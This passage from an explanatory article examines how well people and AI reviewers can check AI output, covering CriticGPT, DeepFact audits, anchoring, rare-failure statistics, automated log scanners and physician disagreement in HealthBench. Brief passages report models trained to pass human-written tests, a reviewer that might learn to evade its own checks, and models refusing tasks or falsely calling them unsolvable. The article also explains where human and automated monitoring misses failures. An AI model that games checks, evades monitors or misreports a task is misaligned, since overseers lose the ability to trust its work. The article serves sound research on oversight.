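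Other contractors reviewed the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

Contractors working alone did better on false alarms, raising far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than either model. CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT. Teams, in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's critique, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

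McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews that raised few points, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The choice of bugs should have made the test harder for the models, because contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a model critic had missed in at least one of three tries, although the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs of the same kind, but ChatGPT beat the contractors without that training. The researchers think some people could surely outperform both models, but the contractors were typical of the people whose labels OpenAI was using.

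OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

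The gap between 24% and 6% somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the critiques. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and some contractors may have accepted an objection that was wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes led its trainers to make labelling mistakes. Even so, hundreds of answers labelled "flawless" had real faults, so one person's approval was weak evidence that an answer was good.

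Later reviewing models have reduced the trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built into its coding models. GPT-5 found many serious problems when given only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run the code, it found more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

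False alarms still take up people's time, so the team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for more reliable comments. It describes the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check any comment, and a false alarm wastes another 20 through distraction and lost trust. A comment about a bug that would take two hours to fix later is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right, because (10 + 20) / (120 + 20) = 0.21. If catching the bug would save only 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least 86%.

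In practice, the OpenAI reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by the company's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These rates measure usefulness rather than accuracy, since authors may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

There is also some evidence that newer model reviewers catch bugs that human reviewers miss. Paf (2026), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, writes in *False positive identification rate* that the model reviewer Sashiko caught about half the bugs in a set of patches that people had reviewed, merged and later had to fix. The set included only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so the figure can't show whether the model or people are better reviewers overall, but it does suggest that they miss different things.

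### Specialists checking AI research reports

AI agents that search the web now write long scientific reports. These are harder to check than programs, which a reviewer can run, because checking a single sentence may mean finding and reading several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists can check such reports.

The researchers recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory and public health, and had each work on topics where they had published as first author. Each student wrote six research questions. Research agents built on OpenAI, Google and Qwen models answered the questions, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive all of it.

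The test set had 621 claims from 15 reports. The researchers already knew the correct labels for 143 of them. They had made 120 of these by introducing an error into a sentence from a report, for example by swapping cause and effect, crediting a finding to the wrong paper or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported. When the specialists later saw how the researchers had made these items, they agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

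Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 wrong labels could have been on supported claims, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the false ones, in their own specialties and in reports they had chosen themselves.

A pilot study had suggested some of the reasons. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims, but their performance declined as the session went on. They were also often slower and less accurate when the subject was slightly outside their specialty, such as when specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on how such models retrieve documents, or vice versa.

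Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score. The specialists' labels are the first version of the answer key. A model checks the same claims and must submit evidence and a written argument wherever it disagrees with a label. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares that argument with the case for the existing label and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The researchers then score the model against the revised key. They repeated the procedure with three successively stronger models.

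| Round | Model challenging the labels | Claims needing a specialist's work | Share of specialists' time | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The researchers also tracked how the specialists changed their labels in response to a model. Their percentages match the first auditing round and convert to these counts.

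| Specialist's first label | Model's verdict | Hidden claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The model alone was right about 104 of the 143 claims, or 73%. The specialists auditing it reached 80%, better than either had managed separately, because they accepted most of its good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. But when a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, they didn't disagree, so the wrong label stayed. A later round could reveal the mistake only if it used a model that hadn't made it too.

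Since 84% of the hidden claims were false, specialists could have improved their score just by becoming more suspicious. They did catch more of the 120 planted errors, going from at most 87 at the start to at least 107 by the end. It is less clear whether they also began to reject more true claims, because the final score would allow up to 13 mistakes on the 23 supported claims. This matters for real reports, where most claims are sound; only 27% of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported.

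Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because the specialists returned to the same reports up to three times and no comparison group reread them without a model's help. The answer key could drift towards the verdicts of the models used to challenge it, one of which, DeepFact-Eval, is the researchers' own system. The hidden claims are a partial safeguard, since their labels don't depend on any model's arguments. Huang and colleagues also plan to have specialists carry out a new audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.

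### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, so one might expect people to keep up with AI systems anyway. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. This is easy to check because the answer is short, the check takes one step, and the reader needs no other information.

Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. A reviewer can refute a bad change with one well-chosen test, while an author may have to explore many possibilities to find a correct one. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critique, and larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing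 summaries.

The DeepFact specialists also worked faster when the evidence was in front of them. On average, a disputed claim took 55% as long as a fresh one in the first auditing round and about 30% as long in the next two, although familiarity with the reports probably helped. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* gives a plausible explanation. Specialists who start from scratch have to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor compares two existing arguments.

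Checking loses this advantage when the reader has to collect the evidence. The DeepFact benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take 125 hours to check, about three weeks of full-time work. Citations only partly help, because the cited paper may be outdated or disputed.

Finding an error is also much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a report has five false claims and a reader notices each with probability 0.6, which is within the range for the unaided specialists. The reader has about a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.4⁵), but only about an 8% chance of finding all five (0.6⁵). The reader can therefore reject the report quickly and with good reason, but can't easily certify a corrected version. Labelling a benchmark requires the slower work of checking every claim.

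OpenAI notes that CriticGPT dealt only with errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, but real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. It adds that if a task is complex enough, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to judge the result.

Checking is even harder when training has shaped the output to pass the check. The students in the programming experiment could run any test they liked, but the model had learned to pass the kind of tests people write, so the students needed to think of unusual ones to find its errors.

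Model reviewers may face a version of this problem. When Trębacz and colleagues cut their reviewer's computing budget, its miss rate for known bugs rose faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The reason isn't clear. The test covered only bugs that an earlier model had flagged and people had confirmed, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer catches bugs that both had missed. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the team also watches for signs that it is learning to evade its own checks.

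### Anchoring on a suggested label

Showing annotators a model's suggestion can save time and catch errors, but it also influences the label they choose. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring), and when that answer comes from a machine, they may accept it without enough scrutiny (automation bias). Annotators can influence each other in the same way. In the DeepFact pilot, second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

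In the first auditing round, specialists changed 4 of the 23 hidden claims that they had right and the model had wrong to the wrong answer, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 37%. The model's good corrections fixed 32 labels in the same round, so its influence clearly helped overall. A weaker model would offer fewer good corrections and more chances to mislead.

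These specialists were also unusually well protected against anchoring. They chose a label before they saw the model's verdict. They didn't know how good the models were, and the researchers had told them that both the models' verdicts and their own labels contained errors.

The contractors who worked with CriticGPT had less protection from the model's influence, because its critique was already in the form when they began. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. This may be why the teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. If a person who finds 40% of bugs and a model that finds 70% search independently, together they should find 82% (1 − 0.6 × 0.3). Perhaps the contractors would have found only bugs that CriticGPT had already listed, or perhaps the list discouraged them from searching.

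People may also search less when a model reports nothing. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe.

A simple change to the form may help. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing chatbots such as HR assistants. Reviewers see a model's suggested label and the passages it relies on, but they have no button to approve the suggestion and must pick a label from the full list. This makes it harder to click through a long queue without thinking, although the suggestion is still on the screen. Eight people tried the tool in a three-week pilot, which didn't measure whether the design reduces bias.

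Anchoring matters more than usual in this tool because the tool uses reviewers' labels to decide which model judges are reliable enough to score further answers automatically. Suppose a reviewer working alone would disagree with a judge on 20% of answers, but switches to the judge's label in half of those cases after seeing it. Their measured agreement rises from 80% to 90% even though the judge is no better, so a judge that should have failed the check may pass it.

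Having people label everything before they see a suggestion would prevent this, but it is slow. In DeepFact, the independent first round took almost two-thirds of the specialists' time. A quicker option is to hide the suggestion on a random sample of items. If reviewers agree with the model on 90% of the items where they can see its label and on 80% of those where they can't, the ten-point gap is an estimate of how much of the agreement comes from anchoring.

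## Finding rare errors in a growing volume of output

In the DeepFact test, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false, so the specialists encountered errors frequently. The worst failures of a widely used AI system, such as a dangerous medical instruction or a deleted database, may occur once in thousands or millions of outputs. To show that these failures are that rare, people have to read a great many correct outputs.

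### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs are failures, and reviewers read n outputs picked at random. The chance that none of the n is a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewers find no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a sample that clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The usual standard error isn't useful here because it is zero for any sample without failures. At two minutes per output, the reading time is as follows.

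| Failure rate to rule out | Outputs to review, with no failures | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

Ten thousand hours is more than five years of full-time work for one person, and each new version of the model needs a new review. A limit of 1 failure in 100,000 outputs isn't especially strict, because a system that produces ten million outputs a day would fail 100 times a day.

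A system also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One that fails once in 300,000 outputs, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of producing no failures in 300,000 reviewed outputs. If the reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need to review about 470,000 outputs instead.

All this assumes that reviewers notice every failure they read. If they miss a share m, they notice failures at a rate of only p(1 − m), and the bound on p becomes

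3 / (n(1 − m)).

If reviewers miss 30% of failures (m = 30%), 300,000 clean reviews only show that the failure rate is below 1.4 in 100,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 430,000 reviews, or 14,300 hours.

Extra reading time is better spent on new outputs than on a second reading of the same ones. If each reader independently misses 30% of failures, two readers together miss 9%, and 20,000 hours of double reading on 300,000 outputs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000. Spending the same hours on 600,000 outputs, each read once, gives 0.7 in 100,000. These bounds hold only if the tester knows the miss rate, m, and the misses are random. If reviewers never notice a certain kind of failure, perhaps because it comes in fluent and detailed text, then m is 100% for that kind and reading more outputs cannot bound its rate.

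### Why people miss more when failures are rarer

The miss rate also depends on how often failures occur. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in many other tasks, including baggage screening and the search for road hazards.

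Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were not too faint to see.

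The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But they would probably take more care with what they thought were real patients, so motivation does not easily explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

The effect may be much larger for the rarest targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from an airport security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

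| Task | Targets more common | Missed | Targets rarer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory image search | 50% | 7% | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms | 50% | 12% | about 1% | 30% |
| Fingerprint comparison | majority | 13% | 50% | 29% |
| Airport security game | over 1% | 8% | under 0.15% | 73% |

If reviewers of AI output missed 73% of failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 1.1 million reviews that found no failures, or 37,000 hours at about two minutes each.

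One cause of the effect is that reviewers reasonably let odd features pass when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd feature that is 20 times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones. If half of all outputs are faulty, the output has a 95% chance of being faulty. If only 1 in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is 2%. A reviewer who lets it pass will then usually be right, but will also miss the failures the review is meant to find. Consistent with this, the radiologists raised false alarms on fewer healthy cases in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

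People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Someone who reviewed 240 AI outputs a day, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, would come across a failure about once every 417 working days, so their mind would have plenty of opportunity to wander.

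### Long sessions and planted failures

Attention also declines within a single session. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still dispute why attention declines, according to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), though it cites recent studies in which attention declined less in people who were more motivated and interested.

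A reviewer who spends two minutes on each output reads 15 in half an hour. Reviewers' performance may decline less than that of Mackworth's subjects, who missed a signal if they looked away, because a text stays on the screen until the reader moves on. But the DeepFact annotators could take their time too, and they still got worse as the session went on.

Reviewers of AI output are probably also subject to the low-prevalence effect, missing a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, but the percentages could be quite different from those in the experiments above. None of those experiments used text written by AI, and most involved looking for an object in a picture. The closest is probably *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.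 The fingerprint results in the table, from *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, suggest that the effect also extends to careful comparison of two items. A reader of AI output usually has a harder task than either group, because the next failure may be unlike any the reader has seen before.

One way to help people find rare errors is to plant known failures among the outputs. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 extra targets into a search task and told people after each one where it had been. People then spotted more of the real targets. Several other ideas had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

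Planted targets mostly helped people find similar targets, so planted arithmetic slips may not help a reviewer notice an invented citation. Planting can also make people too suspicious. In a simulated breast screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%.

Planted failures can also be used to estimate m, the reviewers' miss rate in the formula. About 80 are enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within ten percentage points. But if they make up a large part of the queue, reviewers will be more alert than usual and the estimate will be too low. If they are kept to 1% of the queue, reviewers have to read 8,000 outputs to cover all 80, which takes about 270 hours.

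### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already have more AI output than their reviewers can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

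The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
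| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level. The share with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, which still meant about two-thirds more pull requests with comments. The share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, a roughly ninefold increase in number. Much of the extra human review was approvals without a comment. These roughly doubled, while the median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month.

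Other developers reported similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), describing fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up. The paper also quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its coding agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

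Quality seemed to hold up at the company studied by He and colleagues. Developers can reverse a change that causes trouble, and the share of pull requests that were reversals fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden rise in obvious faults, because people notice when a change brings down a service, whether or not anyone reviewed it. The AI reviewers may also have caught as many faults as the people they replaced, or the human reviews may never have caught many.

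But a reversal happens only after someone has noticed a fault and decided to undo the change instead of repairing it:

share reversed = share faulty × share noticed × share undone once noticed.

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, developers notice half of these, and they undo every one they notice. The reversal rate is 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% while developers notice only a third, the reversal rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has doubled from 2% to 4%. Less human review could well cause both changes, so the reversal rate is least informative when the company most needs it.

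Developers may also have repaired faulty changes more often instead of undoing them. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is harder to maintain.

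### Scanning logs automatically

When people can't read everything, a program can choose what they read. AI agents leave logs of their messages, reasoning and actions, and a scanner searches these logs for signs of a particular problem. The scanner can be a simple keyword search or a language model with written instructions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, includes an example scanner built to check whether models had done badly on a cybersecurity test because they refused to attempt the tasks.

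A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many, because models refuse in varied language. The team then had a language model sort each log into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Compared with human labels on 400 samples, the model chose the right category 99.0% of the time. But when the team read the results, it found a problem with the definition of refusal. Some models had given up and claimed that the task was unsolvable, so the team rewrote the instructions to count this as an indirect refusal.

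Scanners can save a lot of reading. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 outputs and a scanner flags every failure along with 1% of the sound outputs. Out of 300,000 outputs, it flags about 3,000, which people can check in 100 hours instead of the 10,000 it would take to check them all. Failures are also less rare among the outputs people check, since about 1 in 1,000 flagged outputs is a real failure. A filter that removes the obvious failures before people see the rest makes failures rarer among the outputs they check. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because the better the filter works, the more likely people are to miss the failures that get past it.

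Testers can't easily tell whether the scanner flags every failure. They have to try it on known failures, and by the rule of three, a scanner that catches all 30 of 30 known failures may still miss up to about 10% of failures in general. If failures occur once in 100,000 outputs, finding 30 real ones means searching about 3 million outputs. Testers can make up examples instead, or use a broad scanner to collect candidates and label those by hand, as Dubois and colleagues suggest. But made-up failures may be easier to detect than real ones, and a broad scanner also misses some kinds of failure. Statistical methods can correct a failure count for the scanner's mistakes, but they too need labelled examples.

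Dubois and colleagues therefore advise testers to check a sample of the outputs that the scanner did not flag. This can reveal that a scanner misses many failures, but it can't show that it misses almost none. If people read 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures, the remaining failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. That would be nearly 300 missed failures among the 297,000 unflagged outputs, compared with the three that the scanner found. How many labelled examples a scanner needs is one of the guide's open questions.

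### Asking easy questions many times

Another way to save human time is to use each reference answer more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model has to answer correctly across repeated runs and across the variants, so an occasional failure still counts.

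The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Given several attempts, they could solve every family, but on average they solved only 85.8% of families consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The leading models made 73% of their errors on questions about what is in an image.

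A program scores the outputs, and reaching 300,000 of them takes about 550 runs of each question. Even if each reference answer takes ten minutes, the human work totals 91 hours, less than a hundredth of the 10,000 hours of reading.

Easy questions also make wrong reference answers less likely, but a single wrong one distorts the measured failure rate more when the true rate is very low. One wrong reference answer among 544 makes a perfect model appear to fail 0.18% of the time, about 180 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Such an error is easy to spot because a reliable model will "fail" the same question on every run.

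The failure rates on Humanity's First Exam do not carry over to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam over-represents questions that models get wrong. It also leaves out long reports, proofs and other work that people find hard to check.

Extra runs can't compensate for a small number of questions either. If a model answers all 544 questions correctly on all 550 runs, it is very reliable on those questions, but there may be other easy questions that it always gets wrong. By the rule of three, these could make up as much as 3/544, or 0.6%, of all questions of this kind. If the four variants in a family amount to only one independent question, the limit rises to 3/136, or 2.2%. Lowering these limits requires new questions, and someone has to write a reference answer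 for each.

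## When qualified experts disagree: judging medical answers

A biopsy can prove that a radiologist missed a cancer on a mammogram, but many medical judgements have no such check. Suppose a patient describes mild chest pain to a chatbot. After reading the conversation carefully, 60% of qualified doctors would send the patient to an emergency department, while 40% think an appointment within a few days is enough. Anyone who writes a reference answer for this case has to choose between the two recommendations.

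Asking more doctors makes the majority verdict more stable and shows how divided they are, but it doesn't establish who is right. Suppose 60% of competent doctors would send a patient to the emergency department. A majority of a five-doctor panel would favour that answer 68% of the time, so about one panel in three would record the opposite answer. With 101 doctors, the figure rises to 98%. But the next competent doctor would still have a 40% chance of disagreeing with that majority, and the test would count that doctor's answer as an error.

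### HealthBench: how often physicians agree

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should contain and avoid. The rubrics have 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which of them a reply meets. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that about 86% of the criteria are specific to one conversation. The rest come from 34 shared "consensus criteria", one of which is about emergency referrals.

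A single contested criterion can change a score greatly. If a rubric offers 20 points and the emergency referral is worth 7 of them, two physicians who disagree only about the referral will give the same reply scores that differ by 35% of the available points.

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", much of the agreement would have arisen by chance, and Cohen's kappa works out at only about 0.36.

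OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its measure was macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "met" is far more common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on 3,000 cases. One can estimate what a physician would score against another physician. With the rates above, both say "met" in about 66% of cases, both say "not met" in 12%, and they split in 22.5%. For each verdict,

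F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + split),

which gives 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", or 0.68 on average.

GPT-4.1 therefore predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does, but this doesn't make it the better judge of medicine. A grader can beat individual physicians on this measure just by always giving the majority verdict. On a case that divides physicians 60–40, such a grader will match a random physician 60% of the time, while two random physicians will match each other only 52% of the time.

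### Slips, missing information and open questions

Physicians may disagree because one of them was careless, because the conversation left out something they needed to know, or because medicine has no settled answer. Each cause needs a different remedy, so Borgohain and Mariathas tried to separate them.

A few careless or unusually harsh physicians can't explain the disagreement. The grader's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Any physician can still misjudge a particular case, but HealthBench's data can't show how often this happens because no physician graded the same case twice. It may be common. In a study of breast biopsies cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who were shown a slide with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer)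 a second time repeated their earlier reading only 53% of the time.

To study the other two causes, they used labels that physicians had given to some of the conversations in a separate process.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is unclear | 3,420 | 28.0% |

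Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement between cases, but they could be more useful than that figure suggests. If better-written conversations lowered the 28.0% disagreement rate to that of the other two groups, about three in ten of the disagreements in the table would disappear.

More surprisingly, unsettled medical questions caused no extra disagreement, probably because the physicians were grading replies rather than choosing treatments. When the evidence is unsettled, a good reply makes that clear, and two physicians who would treat the patient differently can still agree on whether it does. Consistent with this, criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups, at 19.2%, while criteria about asking for more context had the highest, at 30.0%.

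Physicians agree less when the judgement is about values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians read 50 cases and labelled whether each possible decision promoted a given value, violated it or did neither. Pairs of physicians gave the same label 59.0% of the time, even though all eight had helped write or approve the benchmark.

The evidence so far on whether clearer criteria help is discouraging. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of several rubrics without using human labels. This made model judges agree more with each other but not with people, and on HealthBench it had no detectable effect at all.

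OpenAI used a different approach for a later benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, which is built from conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. Three or more physicians write each rubric and revise it together over three phases, which should catch slips and vague criteria. Where the physicians disagree, though, the final rubric contains whatever they settled on, and a different group might have chosen something else. OpenAI also selected conversations that were difficult for its current models. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this makes the benchmark more likely to include cases where the model's answer was reasonable and the rubric was debatable.

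### Why a weak model can look like an expert

Disagreement among experts also hides differences between the systems under test. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a simple coin-toss model. Suppose the reference answer is a panel's majority verdict, and a share p of experts would give that verdict. Another expert's expected accuracy is then also p. If p is 0.6, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 cases right, but if p is 0.9, the expert will almost certainly do so.

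Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives the right answer half the time, whatever p is. In the table, experts all agree on the clear X-rays and split 60–40 on the contested ones. A weak model gets 75% of the clear X-rays right and guesses on the contested ones.

| Share of X-rays that are contested | Expert | Weak model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| Half | 80% | 62.5% | 17.5 points |
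| 90% | 64% | 52.5% | 11.5 points |
| All | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The expert is equally skilled in every row. On 100 contested X-rays, the 10-point gap wouldn't be statistically significant, so a tester could conclude that the weak model was as good as an expert.

Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 X-rays, and their majority verdict served as the reference answer. Three other radiologists and several AI models then labelled the same X-rays. In each cell below, the first figure is the three radiologists' average accuracy and the second is Gemini 3's.

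| Finding | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 98% / 72% | 90% / 77% | 67% / 62% |
| Lung opacity | 96% / 89% | 83% / 82% | 62% / 59% |
| Enlarged heart | 98% / 91% | 79% / 72% | 66% / 63% |

Gemini 3 was 26 points worse than the radiologists at spotting devices when the panel was unanimous, but only 5 points worse when the panel split 3–2. Across all nine findings, the radiologists averaged 63% on the X-rays with a 3–2 split, close to the predicted 60%. On those X-rays, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro also misleadingly seemed better than Gemini 3, but it did worse on the unanimous ones.

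In the paper, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly the same overall F1 score for an enlarged heart (0.68 and 0.66), but on the unanimous X-rays they scored 0.70 and 0.35. This gap is weak evidence because only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The results for devices are much firmer, with 345 unanimous X-rays, about 158 of them positive.

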